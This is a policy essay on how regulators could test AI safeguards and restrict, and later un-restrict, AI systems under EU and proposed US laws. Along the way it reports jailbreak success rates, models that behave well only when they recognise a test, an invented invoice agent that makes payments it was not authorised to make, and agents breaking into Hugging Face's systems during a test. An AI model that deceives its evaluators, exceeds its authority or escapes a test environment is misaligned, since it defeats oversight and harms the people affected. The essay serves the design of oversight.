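Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%.

Safeguards need very low failure rates because attackers can keep trying. A 99% block rate, like that of Fable 5's new classifier, gives an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. To cut that chance to 5%, a safeguard would have to block about 99.95% of attempts, and demonstrating that rate would take nearly 6,000 trials without a failure.

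Those trials have to differ from one another. If a tester runs the same 100 scenarios 60 times each, and the system nearly always responds the same way to a given scenario, the result provides little more evidence than 100 trials would. The upper bound is then about 3%, not 0.05%. The developer also shouldn't see the scenarios in advance, since it could train the model to pass those and little else.

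### Attackers who adapt

The formula gives the failure rate for attempts like the ones in the test, but a real attacker looks for the attempts most likely to work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measured how much this matters by running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

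| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. A regulator that saw only the random-attack results would have badly underestimated the danger from a skilled attacker.

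For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no successes in 1,500 attacks puts an upper bound of 0.2% on the success rate, but only for attacks that, like these, combine publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI calls the test a floor, not a ceiling. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an August 2026 essay from AI Frontiers, reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

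The cost of finding a jailbreak may be a better condition for lifting a restriction than a block rate, because it accounts for attackers who learn from their failures. The regulator could require that a skilled team with a set budget fail to find a universal jailbreak in several weeks. Passing this test would be little evidence that the model could resist an attacker with ten times the budget. But the test would improve on the usual practice, described in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, of comparing a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, since a new model can be much better than a very bad one and still be easy to break.

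### Models that recognise tests, and repairs with side effects

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deceptive model might behave well until it had passed evaluation. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 0.6% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tester will measure a rate of 0.06%, and running more of the same tests will reduce the margin of error without correcting the underestimate.

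Auditors can look for this by examining the model's internal workings, which Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2. They can also replay real tasks from the company's records, which are harder for the model to recognise as tests than invented ones. The best check is probably to compare test results with results from actual use. If the defect rate is clearly higher in use, the regulator should stop relying on the tests, whatever the reason for the difference.

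Repairs to a model can also cause new faults. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout the model and can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault, whereas replacing a ship's compressor doesn't change how the rudder works. Retraining may also leave the dangerous ability in place. O'Brien and colleagues note that training with human feedback, a common way of correcting a model, steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the ability to produce them. A new jailbreak might then reach the same ability.

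After a repair, the auditor should repeat the whole audit, not just the tests that failed, and include many harmless requests to see whether the model now refuses them. The auditor also has to confirm that the company is deploying the version that passed. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with a statistical signature, a pattern in the outputs that identifies the model.

### A worked example

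In this invented example, a company runs an AI agent that handles a million invoice tasks a day for small businesses. An auditor gives it 2,000 realistic tasks. In 12 of them, the agent does something it has no authority to do, such as paying an invoice that the customer only asked it to check. That is a rate of 0.6%, so the regulator should expect about 6,000 unauthorised actions a day. Because this estimate is based on only 12 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3,100 to 10,500, but even 3,100 is unacceptable.

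The regulator limits the agent to 10,000 tasks a day and requires a person to approve each one. In trials, the reviewers catch 90% of unauthorised actions.

| | Tasks a day | Unauthorised actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |
| Cap | 10,000 | 60 |
| Cap and human approval | 10,000 | 6 |

The cap reduces the risk most, and it also makes human approval practical. If each check takes a minute, 10,000 tasks a day need about 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, while a million would need more than 2,000. But the cap leaves 990,000 tasks a day that somebody else has to do. The company should reserve the 10,000 tasks the agent can still do for the customers who would be worst off without it.

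A restriction on tools might disrupt the agent's work less than the cap. If all 12 unauthorised actions were payments, the regulator could stop the agent from making payments and let the rest of its work continue at full volume. But 12 cases are too few to rule out other kinds of unauthorised action. By the same reasoning as before, these could make up as much as 22% of the total, or about 1,300 a day. The cap is safer until the auditor has seen more cases.

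### The lifting condition

The regulator lets the company begin lifting the restriction when the rate of unauthorised actions is below 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The test is hard to pass even for an agent that meets the condition. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half what the condition allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. The regulator could instead allow up to three failures in 77,500 trials, which would be equally strong evidence, and the same agent would then pass 46% of the time. Longer tests are fairer to a developer whose repair has worked, but they keep the restriction in place longer.

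The regulator has to choose the test in advance and count every attempt. Otherwise the company could keep retraining the agent until one version passed by chance. If it tested 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would complete 30,000 trials without a failure.

Under the cap, the agent handles 30,000 real tasks every three days. The company could collect the evidence from this live work, with people approving every task, which largely avoids the problem of the model detecting that it is being tested. Because the reviewers miss one unauthorised action in ten, the number of tasks should rise to about 33,000.

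The 90% figure may not last. Before the repair, a reviewer who checks 480 tasks a day will see about three unauthorised actions among them. If the repair brings the rate down to 1 in 10,000, the same reviewer will see one roughly every 21 working days, and will probably start approving tasks without much thought. The company can measure this effect by adding a few fake unauthorised actions each day and counting how many the reviewers catch.

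### Returning in stages, and when to go back

At a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100 unauthorised actions a day, compared with the six expected under the restriction. The restriction should therefore be lifted in stages, starting when the lifting condition is met.

| Stage | Tasks a day | Minimum length | Human checks | Unauthorised actions a day at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
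| 1 | 10,000 | One week | Approval of every task | 1 |
| 2 | 100,000 | Two weeks | Approval of payments, review of all logs | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | No end date | Review of a random sample | 100 |

To keep unauthorised actions to six a day at full volume without human approval, the rate would have to be below 6 in a million. Proving that before the agent returns would take 500,000 trials without a failure. The two-week second stage can supply the evidence instead, because the agent handles 1.4 million tasks during it. If the company finds no more than three unauthorised actions in that stage, including any that reviewers stopped, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 6 in a million and allow full volume.

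The order also needs a trigger for restoring the limit. In the second stage, the regulator might set the trigger at 20 unauthorised actions in one day. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the agent would reach 20 by chance on only about one day in 290. If the rate is twice as high, the agent has a roughly even chance of reaching 20 on any given day, so the problem should show up within a few days. If the repair has failed completely, the agent will reach 20 in under an hour.

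These figures apply only if the reviewers find every unauthorised action in the logs. If they find only half, the trigger should fall to about 12. A single very harmful action, such as emptying a customer's account, should restore the limit even if the count is below the trigger.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic restrictions where people would react too slowly. Software could return the agent to 10,000 tasks a day as soon as the count reaches the trigger. They also want people to be able to intervene when automatic systems miss something, and cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. The agent's reviewers should have a similar power, because they may notice a strange pattern long before it produces 20 countable actions.

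Companies' policies are a poor source for these numbers. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most of the policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues recommend an approach closer to a regulator's order. Each level of risk has a required level of protection, and a company that can't provide it must pause.

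The company will probably want to improve the agent during the return, perhaps with a new tool or a newer model. Any such change should send the agent back to the first stage, unless an independent auditor confirms that the change can't affect what the agent does without permission. Developers update their systems often, so this rule could easily become the most expensive part of the order. It also gives the company a reason to leave a working repair alone until the return is complete.

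## Who could order a restriction on an AI system

Whoever imposes a cap like the one on the invoice agent needs the legal power to do so and access to the evidence for it. AI laws often give the power and the access to different bodies, or don't create the power at all.

The European Union's AI Act covers both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Two state laws, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, cover frontier models. US federal agencies must follow a 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, on the AI they use. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict frontier models.

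| Regime | Who audits, and who sees the result | Who can restrict | Test | How long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints; the Commission | The Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | No set period | EU courts |
| EU, high-risk systems | The maker, or a private certifier for some systems; national authorities on request | National authorities; certifiers, through the certificate | A breach of the Act, or a risk to health, safety or rights | Until corrected | National courts; an appeal procedure for certificates |
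| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Apparently nobody | None | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | No required yearly audit; the state receives incident reports | Nobody | None | – | – |
| M-25-21 | The agency that uses the AI; the White House budget office | The same agency | Failure to follow minimum practices | Until it complies | Waiver within the agency |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An independent auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the biggest developers; the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing within the department, then a federal court |

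### Europe's two sets of powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the evaluation can include access to the source code. A panel of scientists can also prompt an evaluation by warning the office about a particular risk.

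Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. All three requests must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has also raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale risk, but the article sets no further test for withdrawal. The harshest measure oddly has the vaguest test, although the EU courts would also expect a withdrawal to be proportionate.

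A developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises and make them binding, much as PHMSA does with a consent order. But the article sets no review date and doesn't require the Commission to state the conditions for ending a restriction.

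National authorities oversee high-risk systems, with powers similar to those in ordinary product safety law. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it gives the operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the operator fails to act, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country. It informs the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, the other member states must take restrictive measures too.

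These powers will have little use for some time because the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Of these regimes, Europe's certificate rules link audits to restrictions most directly. Makers of some high-risk systems need a certificate from a private company that the authorities have approved, and this certifier periodically audits the maker's quality management. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the maker fixes the problem by a deadline, and it doesn't have to persuade a government official first. However, the maker chooses and pays the certifier, an arrangement that led to false pollution reports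 in Gujarat. Makers of most systems for sensitive uses do their own assessments instead, so they have no certificate to suspend, withdraw or restrict.

### State laws and bad audits

Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether frontier developers comply with their safeguards. It mentions no restriction after a bad audit, so pressure on the developer would presumably come from publicity and the threat of enforcement.

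New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the provision closest to an operating restriction, but amendments agreed with the governor removed it.

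California's SB 53 likewise relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Two other California bills dealt with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued over an injury could have cited the certificate in its defence. After a bad audit, the developer could have lost the certificate and the defence but kept the model running. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. This might have made audits more honest, but it would not have given anyone power over the audited systems.

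In all three states, then, a bad audit does not appear to trigger a restriction.

### When the government is the customer

M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025, requires federal agencies to stop any of their own high-impact uses of AI that don't follow its minimum practices. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices, which include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

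Unlike the state laws, the memorandum requires an agency to stop using a system that fails a check. It also lets the agency resume once it follows the practices. But the agency checks its own compliance. The reviewer must not have worked on the system but can be a colleague of the people who did. An agency that depends on a tool has a reason to judge it compliant, or to decide that it isn't high-impact in the first place.

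An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a required practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. Comparing an agency's number of waivers with its number of high-impact uses would be one way to judge how strict it is. An agency's order to stop using a system covers only its own use, so the supplier can keep selling the defective system to other customers.

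### How an audit would work under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it does. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would have to publish a redacted copy and send one to the Commerce Department.

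Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. This improves on the usual arrangement, in which the company reads the report first.

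If the report recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether the developer's response is adequate. By day 30 the Under Secretary has both the response and the verifier's opinion.

If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the verifier makes that determination, so a verifier that takes three weeks to decide would still comply. The Secretary has no deadline for responding. An annual auditor has no similar duty to refer a danger, which matters for developers that are large but not very large.

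### The gap between a deficiency and a catastrophe

The Secretary could restrict a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

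Many serious defects would fall well short of this. The Secretary could not impose the cap even if the invoice agent ran on a frontier model and each of its 6,000 unauthorised payments a day averaged $1,000. The agent would misdirect $6 million a day and take about 167 days to reach $1 billion, and even then the loss would come from a million separate payments.

Even for dangers on the right scale, the Under Secretary could do little about an ordinary deficiency. The bill sets fines for developers that obstruct the verifier, submit no response or misrepresent what they have done, but not for those that fail to carry out the verifier's recommendations. A developer could apparently describe a weak plan, receive an opinion that the plan is inadequate, file both on time and carry on. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but it would mainly confirm the problem.

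One indirect way to restrict a system is to enforce the developer's own framework. A developer has to comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction if it doesn't. If the developer promises in the framework not to deploy a model without certain safeguards, a judge could order it to keep that promise. This would be slow, and it would give developers a reason to promise less.

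The gap may also be narrower than it looks, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require the catastrophe to be near. A model that could help someone make a pathogen next year already poses a foreseeable and material risk. But "imminent" normally means the harm is close, and a developer would argue for that reading in court.

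Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill. But it wants the government to have tools for closing gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026). Congress could adopt European aviation's practice of escalating findings when operators don't fix the problem. The Under Secretary could then impose a partial restriction when a verifier has called a plan inadequate and the developer has not improved it within, say, 60 days.

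### Emergency orders, day by day

The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The order would take effect when the developer received it. If every step took the maximum time, the process would run like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
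| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the case |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

An early request for a hearing can shorten the time a provisional order lasts, because the order lapses seven days after the Secretary decides the case. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary can't extend a provisional order by issuing another on the same facts.

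The FRONTIER Act has good rules for lifting an order. Each order would have to state the criteria for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to end the order, wholly or in part, once the developer met the criteria or the imminent risk had passed. A developer could apply to have the order ended at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. The main omission is that an order wouldn't have to name anyone to verify the repair.

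An order could also apply only to certain users, purposes or ways of accessing a model, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. It would cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on the original's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. It would bind outsiders only if they knew of the order and acted together with the developer. People with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded open weights could keep using them.

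At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that term, whereas PHMSA has to show that an emergency order is more likely than not to be valid. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A court could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A developer could therefore spend up to 45 days under a restriction without an ordinary court hearing. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted less than half that long.

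Public notice is weaker than it should be. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to end an order, but not provisional orders. If a provisional order lapsed, the public might never learn from the government that it had existed. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer that barely qualifies as very large takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would exceed its daily revenue. For a developer ten times that size, the same fine would be less than a quarter of daily revenue, which is presumably why the bill also allows prison sentences of up to ten years for wilful violations.

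### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The Kill Switch Act would mainly require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The details below come mostly from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

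| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | DHS, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Which systems | Trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over $100 million of computing to train, and at least $500 million earned in the previous year by an operator offering the system to others |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
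| Technical preparation | No specific duty | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down the system |
| Maximum fine for defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The duty to prepare is the best part of the Kill Switch Act, because a regulator can't order a partial restriction that the developer can't carry out. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the duty includes being able to restrict access. Anthropic had to shut out everyone in June partly because it couldn't identify foreign users in real time. Developers that had built and tested such controls in advance would have options between leaving access open to everyone and shutting everyone out.

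The bill's coverage is much less sensible. A newly released model has earned nothing in the previous year, so it would seem to be exempt when the public is first exposed to it, unless its income is combined with an earlier version's. The bill also covers only systems offered to others, so it leaves out models that a company uses internally, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which started during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others.

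A sensible law would combine the Kill Switch Act's technical duty with the FRONTIER Act's requirements for audits, reasons and time limits. Otherwise, the two bills would give two departments overlapping powers. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only federal one for imminent catastrophic risks, so Congress would have to decide which department was in charge.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

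Neither bill had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended in early January, when Democrats would take over the House majority. His colleagues had just elected him to the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats.

The FRONTIER Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could get a vote in December. By 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Any bill that hadn't passed when the new Congress convened on 3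 January 2027 would have to start again.

The proposal Trahan outlined on 19 November would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast reported. Depending on its wording, that power could cover many defects that fall short of a catastrophe. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to the outlet's article *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

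Her November outline would also let a state law survive if it was more protective than the federal one. The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before the first audit began.

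This dispute started with a June draft that combined similar safety rules with a three-year limit on state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The July bill's limit on the states has no end date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, made a similar point at a conference on 1 December, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, an industry representative, replied that companies need one consistent standard and that differing rules fall hardest on small businesses.

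The case for uniform rules is fairly strong for audits, since 50 versions of the same audit would waste the time of scarce auditors. It is weaker for emergency restrictions, because if only one official in the country can restrict a model, nobody else can act when that official is mistaken or unwilling.

### Political misuse

An administration could use a safety power to punish a company it dislikes, or to extract favours from one. The export-control order of June 2026 makes this a practical concern, given the government's existing dispute with Anthropic.

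The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring written reasons and notice to Congress, and by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an attempt to bypass the procedure. But the rule covers only restrictions made for that reason, so an official could avoid it by citing trade policy or foreign access instead. The developer would then have to prove that this wasn't the real reason.

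The Secretary would also have a lot of freedom. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before acting, but appoints that official and can ignore the advice. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for conducting one, so a Secretary who published none could skip the assessment. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods. It could also let a judge review any provisional order that lasts longer than two weeks, which would still leave time to deal with a real emergency.

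The June order relied on powers that already existed, so the lack of a specific law would not prevent misuse. A narrow power with published conditions is probably safer than leaving officials to improvise.

### Weak technical capacity

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill switch law immediately against cyber intrusions. His doubt about speed is reasonable, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over just three days in July. A department that first hears of an incident after 15 days can only help to prevent later ones.

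The emergency power is better suited to defects that an auditor finds before an accident, because officials have time to check them. Licensed verifiers would supply expertise that the Commerce Department lacks, and the Under Secretary could have their findings reproduced. However, the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Together these periods come to about 18 months, even if the first licence is issued on the day the rules appear. The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the start, well before the verifiers best able to inform them were in place.

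There may also be too few good verifiers. The bill requires GAO to report every year on how many there are and how independent they remain, which is useful but won't train more of them. Until there are enough, the department should probably limit itself to defects that it or a second laboratory can reproduce, such as a jailbreak.

### Harm to competition

Thierer also objects that companies may meet a government standard and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety". This can happen with any minimum standard. But competition also pushes developers to release models before their rivals, and a minimum standard limits how much safety they can give up to release first. The objection is strongest against rules that prescribe one test for years. Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids locking in one test by letting competing verifiers improve their methods.

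Because developers choose their verifiers, verifiers could compete by being lenient. The Under Secretary can revoke the licence of a verifier that approves an inadequately protected model, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might stay in business for years. Random rechecks of verifiers' work would catch more lenient verifiers, and Congress could also copy the Gujarat experiment's way of assigning and paying auditors.

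These bills threaten small developers less than the objection suggests, because only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI would need the annual audit. The larger risk is probably to competition among the leading companies, because an order against one would send its customers to the others. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to treat models with the same weakness alike. But its exemption for publicly available information doesn't apply if the only other source is another AI model, so a developer couldn't claim it just because a competitor's model provides the same information.

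Large developers may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiating the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Their knowledge is useful, but they can't be relied on to volunteer for the restrictions most likely to affect them. This may be why audits have attracted wider support than the power to act on their findings.

### An incentive not to look

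If finding a defect can lead to a restriction, a developer may prefer not to find it. Suppose that a defect exists. It will cost the developer *C*<sub>1</sub> if the developer finds and reports it, and *C*<sub>2</sub> if someone else finds it later, which has a probability *a*. Ignoring the cost of the search, looking is cheaper on average only if

*C*<sub>1</sub> < *aC*<sub>2</sub>.

If outsiders would find one defect in five, a developer that cares only about its own costs will not look for defects unless one that outsiders find costs it more than five times as much as one it reports itself. Real developers have other reasons to look, including their reputations and the harm a defect could do, but a smaller difference in cost would still discourage them.

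A regulator can change all three numbers. Compulsory outside audits raise *a*, and penalties for concealment raise *C*<sub>2</sub>. The regulator can lower *C*<sub>1</sub> by waiving fines for defects that developers report themselves, as the NRC sometimes does, and by choosing the narrowest restriction that works. Testing before release lowers *C*<sub>1</sub> further, because no customers lose service. The regulator can do all of this and still stop a dangerous model from running when its developer has reported the defect.

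The Kill Switch Act's exemption for structured testing also protects developers that look for problems in their models, because a model that misbehaves in a sealed test doesn't create a reportable incident. But the exemption should end once a model gets out of the test environment. If the model breaks into another company's computers, the harm to that company is the same whether or not the model started in a test.
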